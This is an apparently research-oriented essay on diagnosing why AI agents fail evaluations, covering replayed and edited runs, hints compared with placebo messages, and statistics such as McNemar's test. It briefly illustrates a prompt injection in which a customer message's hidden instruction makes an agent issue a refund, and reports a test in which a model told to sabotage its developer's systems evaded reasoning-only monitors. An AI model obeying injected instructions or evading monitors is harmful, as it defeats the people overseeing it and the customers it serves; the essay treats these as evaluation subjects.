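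In DoVer's two sets from Who&When, the average chance rate was probably below 30%, because only 17.6% of the re-runs succeeded even with edits. But the rate may have varied widely between tasks. If the team had a 50% chance of success in a third of the trials and no chance in the rest, and the edits did nothing, about 17% of re-runs would succeed and DoVer would validate about 17% of the diagnoses. The actual figures were 17.6% and about 16%. Some edits clearly helped, as the Chicago example suggests, but the success rates alone do not show that the edits had any effect.

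Many of the successes on GSMPlus are even more likely to be due to luck. The team had solved 91% of the 2,400 problems on its first attempt, and Ma and colleagues collected the failures from that single attempt. A team that usually solves such problems may well solve one it has just failed if it tries again.

The problem gets worse as agents improve. Canale and Soulis tried to collect repeatable failures from Qwen 3.8 Flash, a stronger agent than most of those in their study. In 210 attempts at 70 tasks, they found only three failures that recurred in at least two of three fresh attempts. When they restarted these three runs without changing anything, the agent succeeded 60%, 80% and 80% of the time, so almost any edit would have seemed to repair them.

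To guard against luck, *VERSE* counts a repair only if a second replay also succeeds. If the edit has no effect, this lowers the probability of wrongly counting it as a repair from 30% to 9% for an agent that succeeds 30% of the time, but only from 80% to 64% for one that succeeds 80% of the time. Comparing edited and unedited replays deals with the problem directly, but it takes more than a few runs. With three edited and three unedited replays, if the edit has no effect and three of the six succeed, there is still a 1 in 20 chance that the successes are exactly the three edited replays.

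Luan and colleagues made this kind of comparison. They used a model and a set of rules to spot suspicious steps, such as an agent repeating itself or contradicting its own plan, and restarted the run at such a step with an instruction to fix the problem. One such edit per run repaired 20.2% of the 536 failures. Intervening at a random step, without information about the symptoms, repaired 3.7%, and rerunning the whole task up to three times repaired 6.9%. The benefit of the targeted edits therefore went well beyond that of giving the agents another chance. However, the targeted and random interventions differed in both the choice of step and the advice, so the results do not show how much each contributed.

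An agent can also pass on a second attempt without fixing what went wrong, so checking only the score can mislead an evaluator. For example, one task asked how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023. The original run failed because the web pages the agents retrieved did not contain the weather records. In a full rerun, the agents still lacked the records, but they guessed 30% from general weather patterns, and the grader accepted the answer.

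### When a model predicts the outcome

DoVer reruns the agents after each edit, but *CausalFlow* does so for only one of its four benchmarks. *CausalFlow* tries up to three replacements for each step of a failed run and counts the run as repaired if any of them succeeds. By this measure, it repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%).

| Benchmark | Failures repaired | How the researchers checked success |
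|---|---|---|
| MBPP (short Python programs) | 201 of 488 (41.2%) | Ran the new program |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 173 of 330 (52.4%) | A model predicted the outcome |
| SealQA Hard (web questions) | 32 of 146 (21.9%) | A model predicted and graded the outcome |
| MedBrowseComp (medical web questions) | 149 of 335 (44.5%) | A model predicted and graded the outcome |

Only the 201 MBPP repairs, 36% of the total, were tested by an actual rerun. The paper's appendix is inconsistent about GSM8K, but according to its description of the experiment, a model predicted those outcomes. The MBPP figures are also inconsistent, because the paper reports 523 passes and 488 failures, a total of 1,011, for only 947 tasks.

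A predicted success can be wrong because the model must predict what the agent would have done next and what a website would have returned. The researchers reviewed 30 repairs from each of the two web benchmarks by hand. Excluding unclear cases, their judgments matched the model's on 91% of the SealQA repairs and 86% of the MedBrowseComp repairs. This is some evidence that the grading is reliable, but reading a predicted run cannot confirm that the agent would have behaved that way.

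Some of the apparent repairs may also have worked only because they hinted at the correct answer. As in DoVer, the model that wrote the repairs saw the answer and was told not to use it directly. When the researchers withheld the answer, the success rate of individual repairs fell from 63% to 41% on SealQA but rose slightly on MBPP, where running the program determines the outcome. Seeing the answer therefore mattered most where a model predicted the outcome.

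Trying many replacements adds to these errors. A failed GSM8K run has about eight steps to test, which allows 24 replacements. If the predicting model wrongly accepted just 2% of useless replacements, and its errors were independent, it would find at least one false repair in about 38% of runs.

Real replays have the same problem if one success among many attempts is enough. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 237 conversations in which a model did worse when it received a task bit by bit than when it received everything at once. They replaced the model's earlier replies, about six per conversation, one at a time with the word "Acknowledged". After each replacement, they replayed the user's later messages and let the model answer them again. The edit adds no information, so any real improvement must come from removing the old reply.

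In the tasks with a simple pass or fail, 48.4% of the failed conversations had at least one edit that led to success. Some of these replays might have succeeded without an edit, so the figure alone is not strong evidence that the old replies did harm. If each unedited replay had a 10% chance of succeeding, and the outcomes were independent, 47% of conversations would have at least one success in six attempts. Li and colleagues addressed this by also running unedited replays for some of the conversations with one model, Qwen3-14B. The edits still improved its results on average, so regeneration alone does not explain the benefit for that model.

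A high repair rate does not show that a method diagnosed the failures accurately, even when every repair is real. On MBPP, a simpler method called Self-Refine repaired 80% of failures, about twice as many as *CausalFlow*, by having the model criticise and rewrite its own program. Self-Refine could rewrite the whole program, so it did not have to identify the faulty step. *CausalFlow* made smaller changes, which are better evidence of where the fault lay.

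Another approach is to tell the agent what it did wrong and run it again. *Where LLM Agents Fail and How They Can Learn From Failures* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called AgentDebug, which looks for the root-cause error that led to later ones. It classifies errors by whether they involve memory, reflection, planning, action or the surrounding system. The paper reports improvements of 17% in locating the faulty step and up to 26% in task success. Rerunning the agent avoids the uncertainty of predicting the outcome, but an agent that gets feedback also gets another attempt, so it should be compared with agents that get another attempt without the diagnosis. In experiments by Luan and colleagues, general criticism of the final answer repaired about 4% of failures in up to three attempts, compared with 6.9% for plain reruns.

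### Repeating a decision without correcting it

*Causal Agent Replay* can find influential steps without anyone writing a correction. It restores the run to a given step, has the same model make the decision at that step again, and continues the run many times. If the failure rate falls, the run could still have succeeded from that point.

Suppose a customer's message contains a hidden instruction to issue a full refund. The agent looks up the order, decides to grant the refund and then issues it. If the agent makes the wrong decision 60% of the time, rerunning the failed run from the decision onward lowers the failure rate from 100% to 60%. Rerunning it from the order lookup also lowers the rate to 60%, even if the lookup is irrelevant, because the agent has to decide again. Rerunning it from the final action leaves the rate at 100%, because the agent has already decided.

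The method therefore attributes the failure to the last step that clearly lowers the failure rate when repeated. This step is called the point of commitment, and in this example it is the decision to grant the refund. An evaluator who looked for the largest effect would find a tie between the decision and the harmless lookup.

In *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to programming. They restart agents from intermediate states of failed SWE-bench Verified runs and estimate the probability of success from each one. If this probability fell from 40% before a step to 5% after it, that step would have removed most of the agent's chance of success. They also look for a point after which the agent cannot be expected to recover. They compared these estimates with the steps that four strong models had labeled as the cause of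 failure, and concluded that the labels did not reliably show where to intervene. Models from different families agreed on the exact step in only 21 of 57 cases. The two newest models also reported mistakes in 8 of 10 and 10 of 10 successful runs.

Repeating an agent's decisions is a good way to find unlucky choices, but it misses mistakes the agent makes every time. Repetition doesn't change the outcome in those cases, so no step appears responsible, even though correcting a single action might repair the run. Editing an action is therefore better for finding consistent errors.

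Both methods can also attribute the failure to a step that did no damage by itself. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) explains that a step can have almost no direct effect on the outcome but a large total effect, because it changes what the agent decides later. For example, opening an outdated policy document doesn't change any customer's account, but it may lead the agent to pay the wrong refund.

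When two mistakes cause a failure only together, *Causal Agent Replay* divides the responsibility between them using the Shapley value, a method from game theory. Suppose a run fails only if the agent gets two independent decisions wrong, and it gets each wrong 30% of the time. Repeating both decisions from a failed run lowers the failure rate from 100% to 9%, a reduction of 91 percentage points. Testing the decisions one at a time gives a reduction of 91 points for the first, because repeating it also repeats the second, and 70 points for the second. These add up to 161 points, more than the total reduction of 91.

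The Shapley value starts with both decisions repeated and restores the original mistakes one at a time. It averages how much each mistake raises the failure rate over the two possible orders:

responsibility of each step = ½ × [(0.30 − 0.09) + (1 − 0.30)] = 0.455

The two shares add up to the correct total of 0.91. In a test with these probabilities, the program estimated the shares at 0.44 and 0.45, which confirms that the calculation works on a simple artificial model. *Causal Agent Replay* reports no such test on failures by real agents, where nobody knows the right answer in advance.

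### Several repairs for one failure

Like Ma and colleagues, Canale and Soulis found failures that several different edits could each repair. In one case, an agent that had to compensate a customer for late deliveries failed because a required email was missing or incomplete. Thirteen models each proposed one replacement action.

| Model that proposed the edit | Step | Edit | Successes with edit | Successes without edit |
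|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 and six others | 43 | Send a different email | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-6 Luna | 43 | Send a different email | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34 | Look up a certain order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 34 | Look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42 | Change the amount of a refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

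Rewriting the email at step 43 worked best, but looking up an order nine steps earlier also seems to have helped. A benchmark that accepts only one correct label would mark one of these diagnoses wrong. A bad diagnosis can also do harm, as the agent did worse after the refund edit than when it repeated its original action.

The same pattern appears across all 62 failures in the study. When a model edited the step that the other models chose most often, the success rate rose by an average of 48.1 points over the unedited control. When it edited a different step, the rate still rose by 30.5 points. GPT-6 Astra agreed with the most common choice more often than any other model but came eighth of 13 at repairing runs. However, the differences between models were too small to rank them reliably.

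One failure can have several repairs because a failure usually depends on several things going wrong. A later agent can also repair damage it did not cause, for example by redoing an earlier calculation. Data in *CausalFlow* fit this. In one test on 100 failed GSM8K runs, the researchers tried five replacements for each of 825 steps, and at least two worked at 615 of the steps. That is about six repairable steps per run, although the paper describes most failures as confined to one to three steps. Some of these repairs may be false, because the outcomes on GSM8K are predictions.

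Luck can create the same pattern if the agent is likely to succeed whenever it restarts, which is another reason to subtract the success rate of unedited replays.

*Localizing Emergent Failures in Agentic AI* (2026) replaces the search for one cause with a search for every minimal repair. A minimal repair is a set of edits that makes the run succeed often enough, while no smaller part of that set does. If u and v are two steps, the possible results include:

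- {u} and {v}: editing either step is enough.
- {u, v}: the run recovers only if both steps change.

An evaluator who edits one step at a time will find two causes in the first situation and none in the second. The second situation may help explain why all 13 models failed to repair the same five of the 62 failures that Canale and Soulis studied, since each model could change only one action. Testing sets of edits quickly increases the number of replays. A run of 40 steps has 780 pairs of steps, so replaying each pair five times would take 3,900 replays, even with only one possible edit per step. The researchers tested their approach by removing errors that they had inserted themselves, so they did not have to think of a correction for each step.

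Some failures can't be traced to a particular step. In one experiment, *VERSE* removes steps from a failed programming run for as long as the replay still fails the same tests. In 230 of 235 shortened runs, at least one of the agent's changes to the code remained. The other five runs still failed with all of the agent's changes removed, so those changes weren't needed to produce the failure.

When several edits work, which step counts as "the" cause depends on the definition. Who&When defines it as the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed, while *Causal Agent Replay* defines it as the last point at which a new decision still helps. These definitions can pick out different steps in the same run, even if the effect of every edit is agreed. It is more precise to report how much a given edit at a given step raised the success rate.

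The most useful repair for an evaluator may be one that applies to many runs, even if it is not the earliest or smallest. For example, correcting one email fixes only that run, but a general instruction to check every email against the customer's request might fix many. Under METR's scheme, a failure that such a broadly useful fix removes is likely to be spurious. Replaying one run cannot show that the instruction is broadly useful, so the evaluator would have to add it to the agent's prompt and test it on other tasks.

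## Giving hints and comparing them with uninformative messages

If an evaluator thinks an agent failed for lack of one piece of information, they can supply it as a hint and run the task again. Unlike an edit to a saved run, which changes something the agent did, a hint only adds to what the agent knows. If the agent then succeeds, this suggests that it lacked that information and could do the rest. If it still fails, it may lack something else as well, or the hint may not have addressed the real obstacle.

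However, an agent that succeeds after a hint might have succeeded anyway, so the evaluator also needs runs without the hint, as with edited runs. The interruption might also have made a stuck agent reconsider, whatever the message said. To check, evaluators can send a placebo message that matches the hint in length and timing but contains nothing useful. Neither control helps if the hint supplied part of what the task was supposed to test.

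### Hints that say too much

Suppose an agent has to repair a program that prints wrong dates, and it fails. The evaluator suspects that it never found the faulty file, and could send any of these messages:

| Message (invented example) | What a success would suggest |
|---|---|
| "Check which file produces the dates." | The agent could find the file and repair it, but had not looked |
| "The fault is in calendar.py." | It could identify and repair the fault once it knew where to look |
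| "calendar.py counts months from 0, not 1." | It could write the correction once it knew what was wrong |
| The corrected line of code | It could edit a file |

The weakest message that gets the agent to pass is the most informative, because it leaves the most for the agent to do. Passing after reading the whole reference solution shows little more than that the task can be passed. Each message also needs its own fresh runs, since an agent that has read earlier messages knows more than the current one contains.

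On InterCode, GPT-4o received both weak and strong hints: encouragement to consider other encodings in one exercise, and the flag's location in another.

A hint can also mislead when it fails to help. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) investigated why agents do badly at machine-learning research. The researchers took five recent papers, removed each paper's new method from its code, and asked agents to beat the older methods that remained. An agent running on GPT-5 did so in only one of 15 runs. It might have chosen poor ideas or failed to carry out good ones. To find out which, the researchers gave it a short description of each paper's central idea, without code or settings. The table gives its scores as a fraction of the published method's score.

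| Task | No hint, average of three runs | No hint, best run | Hint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new categories without forgetting old ones | 0.40 | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Processing text about materials | 0.17 | 0.49 | 0.83 |
| Matching images and text | 0.63 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Explaining predictions from time series | 0.64 | 1.07 | No valid result |
| Reusing past experience in reinforcement learning | 0.14 | 0.34 | 0.02 |

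Garikaparthi and colleagues conclude that execution was a bigger obstacle than finding ideas, because the agent did poorly even when given a proven idea. The scores only weakly support this. The average score was 0.53 with the hint (counting the missing result as zero) and 0.39 without it, and the agent completed 56% of the subtasks instead of 27%, so the hint appears to have helped. But the table has only one hinted result per task, and unhinted runs of the same task varied enormously, so the scores are not enough to confirm or reject the conclusion.

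The transcript of the reinforcement-learning run is better evidence, because it shows that the agent had the idea but failed to make it work. The agent's plan correctly described training a model to generate artificial experience, but the generator never produced any, and the store for this data was empty at every check.

The agent might still have been able to make a simpler idea work. It averaged 580 points on this task without the hint and 71 with it. Because of the hint, the agent may have tried a method it could not build instead of one it could. When a hint prescribes a difficult method, a failure shows only that the agent could not carry out that method.

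### Cybench's subtasks

Much of the work on graded help dates from 2024 and 2025, when agents failed most hard hacking exercises and success rates alone showed little about how close they had come. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry et al., 2024) divided each of its 40 exercises into a series of questions leading to the flag. The agent had a limited number of steps and one answer per question before moving on to the next.

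In one exercise, the agent has to get past a website's one-time password. The first question is which file contains the login details, and the second is which file contains the flaw in the password check. GPT-4o got the second question wrong. The third question is about a faulty operator in google2fa.php, which gives away the answer to the second. GPT-4o answered the remaining questions correctly and captured the flag. The questions therefore work as hints as well as tests, and in this run the hint made up for the agent's failure to find the file.

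In single attempts, these questions raised the number of flags captured for four of the eight models, lowered it for three and made no difference for one. The largest change was for Llama 3.1 405B, which rose from three flags to six. Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from seven to six.

Luck could easily explain the drops, since each was a single flag, and a relevant question making an exercise harder would be surprising. The guidance also changed the step limit. An agent had 15 steps for the whole exercise without the questions but five steps per question with them, so it had only five for the question about the flag. When the researchers gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet three attempts with each of four scaffolds, guidance raised the score in six of the eight comparisons and never lowered it.

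Guidance did not help with the hardest exercise, which took the fastest human team almost 25 hours. The questions named the right technique, a length extension attack, but no model managed to carry it out. The agents could still have lacked any of several things, including other cryptographic insights that the solution requires.

### Counting help in bits

Questions and hints vary in how much they reveal, which makes it hard to compare the help that two agents needed. In 2024, Google DeepMind tried to measure such help in bits. One bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options, so choosing one of N equally likely options takes

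help in bits = log₂ N

Suppose an agent proposes eight next actions, and an expert picks the one that works. The expert has supplied log₂ 8 = 3 bits of help. If this happens five times in a run, the agent has received 15 bits. An agent that chose at random from its own proposals would make all five choices correctly with probability (1/8)⁵ = 2⁻¹⁵, or about 1 in 33,000. In this simple case, an agent that received n bits of help would have succeeded alone, by choosing at random, with probability 2⁻ⁿ.

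Real agents don't choose at random, and an agent that usually ranks the best action first needs much less than 15 bits of help. The number of bits also doesn't measure how hard the choice was. Pointing to one of 1,024 files takes 10 bits, whether the agent could have found the file with a single search or would never have recognised it. A hint written in ordinary language has no fixed list of alternatives, so its size in bits depends on what the evaluator assumes the agent would otherwise have considered.

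### OpenAI's three levels of help

OpenAI used a coarser scale for its "cyber range", a set of simulated networks that an agent has to break into. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini system card*, a report published with those models in April 2025, describes two scenarios. In the harder one, the agent starts on one machine at a small online shop and has to reach sensitive data in its cloud storage. The easier one involves only two machines. OpenAI ran each scenario at three levels:

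- **Normal:** the agent gets the goal and a key for logging in to the first machine.
- **With hints:** it also gets a rough plan.
- **With solver code:** it gets part of a program that solves the scenario.

No model solved either scenario on its own or when given the plan. When given the solver code, o3 and o4-mini solved both fairly reliably. OpenAI scored the first two levels by whether at least one of 12 attempts succeeded, and the solver-code level by single attempts, so extra attempts don't explain the difference.

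OpenAI also recorded which milestones the agents reached. In the online shop, they did not get far without hints. The plan told them which parts of the network mattered and in roughly what order. With it, o3 and o4-mini got much further, until they had to run their own commands on the web server. With the solver code, they got past that point. So the plan removed one obstacle but not the next. Scores of zero with and without the plan would have hidden this progress.

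The successes with solver code are harder to interpret. The agents no longer had to write the difficult part of the attack, so they mainly showed that they could read and run a program on a remote machine. Older models sometimes failed even at that because they did not read the code properly.

In August 2025, OpenAI dropped the solver code from its tests of GPT-5 because the code made the task too easy. It kept the other two levels and expanded the range to five scenarios. The main GPT-5 model solved none of them alone and occasionally solved two with hints. A smaller version, gpt-5-thinking-mini, solved one scenario alone and four with hints, including the online shop. OpenAI thinks the smaller model did better because it typically worked for longer.

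How much help an agent seems to need also depends on how many attempts the evaluator allows. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent failed all 16 of its unaided attempts at the easier of the original scenarios. When OpenAI ran 30 attempts for the GPT-5 report, the agent succeeded once. An agent with a 1-in-30 chance of success on each attempt would fail 16 in a row about 58% of the time.

By November 2025, OpenAI was reporting only whether a model passed each scenario in 16 trials. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed all four scenarios that gpt-5-thinking-mini had solved with hints three months earlier. Four scenarios are too few to establish a pattern, but success with a rough plan may be a sign that models will soon succeed without help.

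The hacking tests in the September 2026 system card for GPT-6 Astra have no graded hints. OpenAI had retired its older hacking exercises because models solved nearly all of them. Its experts supervised Astra's attempts to break into a real browser and operating system, but were not allowed to offer knowledge or ideas. Withholding this help is a good way to test what the model can do alone. Astra succeeded against both targets, so there was little failure to investigate with hints.

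The same report does use two levels of help in a test of whether Astra can secretly sabotage OpenAI's systems when told to. The model gets either step-by-step instructions for the sabotage or only the goal. Astra was much better than GPT-5.6 Sol at evading monitors that read only a model's reasoning, particularly when given the instructions.

Success after a hint does not always mean that the hint was enough. In one exercise, Astra received a description of a known flaw in a browser component and the code that had fixed it. It could not exploit that flaw, but it remembered a different one and used that instead. An evaluator who saw only the success would have assumed that the information about the first flaw had been enough.

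### The gating checkpoint

None of these tests compared a hint with an uninformative message. *Beyond End-to-End Success* (Shao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) made that comparison after identifying where in the task its agents were failing.

The researchers' main task tests whether a hacking agent can use information it found earlier. The agent explores a small simulated network and has to find a configuration file and a randomly generated value, which they call the state. It then has to complete a series of other actions before using the value to gain final access. The task has three versions, with 2, 8 and 20 actions between seeing the value and using it.

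Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded in 5 of 15 runs, while the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded in all 15. In most of its failed runs, Flash had never seen the value, even though the problem seemed to be remembering or using it.

To detect this, Shao and colleagues defined ten checkpoints and gave the agent credit for one only when the evidence appeared in the transcript, for example in a command's output, and not just for trying the right action. They then identified the gating checkpoint, the first point at which the agent has what it needs to use the ability under test. Here it is the third checkpoint, where the agent has seen the exact value. An agent that never reaches this checkpoint cannot show whether it would have forgotten the value.

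Since no run can succeed without the value, the success rate splits into two parts:

success rate = share of runs that reach the gating checkpoint × success rate among those runs

For Flash, 6 of 15 runs reached the checkpoint, and 5 of those 6 succeeded:

5/15 = 6/15 × 5/6

Nine of the ten failures therefore happened before the agent had anything to remember. Only the remaining one might have been a failure to reuse the value.

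The researchers used the same method to find problems in two of their other tasks. In one, the agent has to find a secret and use it later. Flash succeeded in four of five runs of the short version and two of five runs of the long one. The other three long runs failed because Flash didn't find a new route that only the long version requires, not because it forgot the secret. It found the secret in all five long runs and used it correctly in both runs where it found the route.

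Another task was meant to compare how agents respond when an ambiguous result clears up on a second try with how they respond when it stays ambiguous. In 20 runs, no agent got a second ambiguous result, because the agents generally switched to another approach after the first one. The task's success rates therefore can't be used to compare the two cases.

### A hint aimed at the wrong stage

A checkpoint shows where runs stop but not why. Shao and colleagues' first hint addressed the ability the task was named for. Late in the run, it reminded the agent of the exact value it had seen earlier. If forgetting was the problem, the reminder would fix it.

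The researchers ran each of five task instances twice, once with the reminder and once with a placebo message. Both runs got far enough to receive their message in only two of the five instances. In those two, the agent succeeded with either message, so the experiment could not show any effect of the reminder. Most of the difficulty came before the point where the agent would have received it.

Hardly any runs received the hint, and it turned no failures into successes. An evaluator who looked only at the final scores might have misread this as evidence that memory was not the problem, or that the agent could not use the value even after a reminder. Evaluators should therefore report how many runs received a hint as well as how many succeeded.

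To better understand the cause, the researchers read transcripts of runs that never reached the checkpoint. In these runs, the agent kept trying to log in without a password or key over SSH, a protocol for controlling a remote machine. It should have explored the services that used HTTP, the protocol for web pages, because these led to the file and the value. The researchers suspected that the agent was confusing the two kinds of service.

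The second hint identified which services used HTTP and which used SSH. It did not reveal the file, the value, any password or the later steps, so the agent still had almost the whole task to do. The placebo message had the same number of bytes and lines but no useful information. The experiment's program delivered either message after the agent completed its second command, whether or not the agent was doing well. A third set of runs received no message.

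### A placebo benefit that did not recur

In a pilot with five task instances, the agent reached the gating checkpoint in all five runs with the hint, four with an uninformative message and two with no message. The uninformative message seemed to help almost as much as the hint, perhaps because any interruption made the agent reconsider.

The experiment is too small to support that conclusion. Six of the ten runs without the hint reached the checkpoint. If the message had no effect, chance alone would put at least four of those six in the placebo group about 26% of the time.

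The researchers used the pilot to settle the design and choose a sample size, then excluded its results from the main study, which used 92 new instances of the version with eight intermediate actions. The apparent benefit did not recur. Among the 85 instances with usable runs of both kinds, Flash reached the checkpoint 55 times with the placebo (64.7%) and 62 times with no message (72.9%).

Flash also did much better without a message in the main study, where it succeeded in roughly 73% of runs, than in the first 15 runs and the pilot, where it succeeded in 8 of 20 (40%). Luck alone would rarely produce so large a gap. Some unnoticed difference between the experiments may have contributed, so it is better to compare runs with a hint to fresh runs without the hint than to the failures that first suggested it.

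### McNemar's test on the paired runs

The main study ran each of the 92 instances three times, once with the hint, once with the placebo and once with no message, for a total of 276 runs. Shao and colleagues fixed the messages, the order of the runs, the main outcome and the statistical test before the study began. They chose reaching the gating checkpoint as the main outcome because they expected the hint to affect it.

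Seven runs crashed because of a fault in the experiment's own software. Five of these had the placebo, which left 87 complete pairs. In each pair, the same model faced the same instance of the task, once with the hint and once with the placebo:

| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Placebo run reached the checkpoint | Placebo run did not |
|---|---|---|
| **Hint run reached the checkpoint** | 54 | 29 |
| **Hint run did not** | 3 | 1 |

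The hint run reached the checkpoint in 83 of 87 pairs (95.4%), and the placebo run reached it in 57 (65.5%). The researchers checked whether chance could explain this difference using McNemar's test, which is designed for paired results with two possible outcomes.

The test uses only the discordant pairs, in which the two runs had different outcomes. The 54 pairs that reached the checkpoint both times and the one pair that failed both times do not favour either message. That leaves 32 pairs, of which 29 favour the hint and 3 favour the placebo. If the content of the message made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a fair coin. The test therefore asks how often 32 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 29 to 3, in either direction:

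p = 2 × [C(32,0) + C(32,1) + C(32,2) + C(32,3)] ÷ 2³²

= 2 × (1 + 32 + 496 + 4,960) ÷ 4,294,967,296

≈ 0.0000026

Here C(32, k) is the number of ways exactly k of the 32 tosses can favour the placebo. The factor of 2 covers equally lopsided results in the other direction. Luck would produce a split at least this lopsided about once in 390,000 experiments.

The p-value does not measure the size of the effect. For that, the pairs that agreed matter too:

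effect = (29 − 3) ÷ 87 = 29.9 percentage points

The 95% interval is roughly 19 to 41 points. If the same 32 discordant pairs had occurred among 5,000 pairs, the p-value would be the same, but the effect would be only half a percentage point.

The table also does not show that the hint caused 29 particular runs to succeed. The agent makes random choices, so some pairs would differ even if both runs received the same message. The three pairs that favour the placebo may be examples of this.

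The crashes could have biased the result because none of them affected a hint run. The researchers therefore recalculated the p-value for the two extreme cases. It would have stayed the same if all five missing placebo runs had reached the checkpoint, and it would have been smaller if none had.

### What the hint established about Gemini 2.5 Flash

The hint also raised final success, from 56 of 87 runs to 82 of 87. Across all three conditions, 205 of the 210 usable runs that reached the checkpoint went on to succeed (97.6%). The initial inference therefore works well here, because the agent could nearly always finish the task once it had the missing information.

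The hint brought many more runs to the checkpoint, but the success rate after the checkpoint was about the same with the hint (86 of 88 runs) as with no message (63 of 65). There is therefore no sign that Flash reaches the checkpoint mainly in runs that are going well and would succeed anyway. If it did, the hint should have added weaker runs and lowered the success rate.

The hint raised the share of runs that reached the checkpoint by 30 percentage points compared with the placebo, and by 23 points compared with no message (86 of 90 runs against 65 of 90). The placebo may have slightly distracted the agent, or the difference between these estimates may be due to chance. The placebo comparison isolates the effect of the message's content, so an evaluator should use it to judge whether the information mattered. The comparison with no message is the right one for deciding whether to add the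 hint to the agent's instructions.

The hint's success also doesn't show that Flash was unable to tell HTTP from SSH, since it reached the checkpoint in most runs without being told. In the runs that succeeded only with the hint, Flash may have lacked the information just because it hadn't checked. A weaker message, such as "Find out which protocol each service uses", would test this. If it worked as well as the full hint, the problem was that Flash hadn't checked, not that it couldn't find out.

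### The reversal with Gemini 3.7 Flash

Shao and colleagues then repeated the study with a newer model, Gemini 3.7 Flash. They kept the 92 task instances, the messages, their timing, the scaffold and the analysis the same, and committed to this plan before seeing any results. One placebo run crashed, leaving 91 pairs:

| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Placebo run reached the checkpoint | Placebo run did not |
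|---|---|---|
| **Hint run reached the checkpoint** | 71 | 1 |
| **Hint run did not** | 19 | 0 |

The newer model reached the checkpoint in 90 of 91 placebo runs (98.9%) but only 72 of 91 hint runs (79.1%). This time, 19 of the 20 discordant pairs favour the placebo:

p = 2 × [C(20,0) + C(20,1)] ÷ 2²⁰ = 2 × 21 ÷ 1,048,576 ≈ 0.00004

The hint lowered the rate at which the agent reached the checkpoint by 19.8 percentage points (95% interval roughly 11 to 29). The drop is very unlikely to be due to chance.

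The newer model did worse with the hint than with either the placebo or no message. The study's totals imply that it reached the checkpoint in 86 of 90 runs (about 96%) with no message. This makes it less likely that the hint looked harmful only because the placebo happened to help.

The hint's effect on final success is less certain. The newer model succeeded in 28 of 91 runs with the hint (30.8%) and 40 of 91 with the placebo (44.0%). In the 40 pairs where only one run succeeded, it was the placebo run 26 times and the hint run 14 times. If the hint had no effect, a split at least this uneven would occur about 8% of the time. The hint probably did not help the newer model finish the task, but the evidence that it prevented some successes is only suggestive.

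More important for explaining failures, the newer model got stuck in a different place. Only 90 of its 249 usable runs that reached the checkpoint went on to succeed (36.1%). The placebo runs make the contrast clear:

| Placebo runs | Failed before the checkpoint | Failed after it | Succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 1 | 56 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 1 | 50 | 40 |

The newer model was better at finding the value but scored lower on the whole task, at 44% compared with 64% for the older model. The old problem had almost disappeared, but failures at a later stage had replaced it. An evaluator who saw only the final scores might have assumed that the same problem had become more severe.

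### Reusing a diagnosis on a newer model

The first result remains valid for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the cause found in that model did not explain the failures of its successor, even with the same task and scaffold. Evaluators therefore have to test a failure explanation again when the model or set-up changes.

Part of that test takes little work. Before trying an old hint on a new model, the evaluator can count how many unaided runs reach the gating checkpoint. If nearly all of them do, missing the checkpoint can't explain many failures, and a hint that targets it can barely help. With the placebo, Gemini 3.7 Flash's rate of reaching the checkpoint was already within about one percentage point of the maximum, so the hint could hardly have improved that rate, though it could still do harm.

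The danger is greatest when a successful hint becomes a permanent part of the scaffold. Suppose an evaluator had read the first study and added the explanation of the protocols to every prompt, which would have been a sensible way to remove a spurious failure from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The evaluator would then have tested Gemini 3.7 Flash with the same prompt, found that it missed the checkpoint in a fifth of its runs, and might have concluded that the newer model still had trouble finding the right service. The added explanation would have made the old failure appear to persist. Evaluators therefore need to remove old hints occasionally and check whether the current model does better without them.

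Shao and colleagues do not establish why the hint harmed the newer model. The hint may have led the model to skip some exploration, or the model may have treated it as a reason to change a plan that was already working. Comparing the transcripts within the 19 pairs would suggest which of these happened, and rewording the hint would test it. Because the researchers used only one version of the message, the harm may also have come from its wording or timing rather than from the information in it.

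The later failures are also unexplained. Reaching the third checkpoint shows only that the agent has seen the value. Before it can use the value, it must learn about the next service and complete eight intermediate actions, and a run can fail at any of these points. Although the task was designed to test whether an agent forgets the value, these failures do not show that the newer model forgot it, and the 36.1% does not measure how well the model reuses information.

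The scaffold may also be responsible. It limits each response to 1,024 tokens and ends a run after the agent makes 12 consecutive formatting errors in its commands. These limits did little harm to the older model once it had seen the value, but the newer one may write longer responses or make different formatting mistakes. The evaluator could count the runs that ended at these limits and then raise the limits.

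The later checkpoints can narrow down the remaining explanations by showing whether the failed runs completed the eight actions. If many did, the researchers' first hint, a late reminder of the value, would become useful. They learned little from it with the older model because too few runs got far enough to receive it. Gemini 3.7 Flash nearly always sees the value, so the same reminder, again paired with a placebo, could test whether the model forgets it.

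## Testing claims that the model lacks the ability

If an agent still fails after an evaluator has repaired the task, added tools, changed the scaffold and given hints, the natural conclusion is that the model lacks the ability. This explanation is the hardest to test because a failure shows only that the model did not do the task on that attempt, under that set-up, and nobody can try every set-up. A single genuine success, however, proves that the model can do the task under some set-up.

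One genuine success is enough to refute the claim that the model can't do the task at all, though it is weak evidence of how reliable the model is. A model without the ability can still pass by making a lucky guess, recalling a memorised answer, exploiting a loophole in the grader or using a hint that gives away the solution, so these explanations have to be ruled out.

### What zero successes rule out

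Failures can still put an upper limit on the success rate. If an agent succeeds with probability p, then n independent runs will all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

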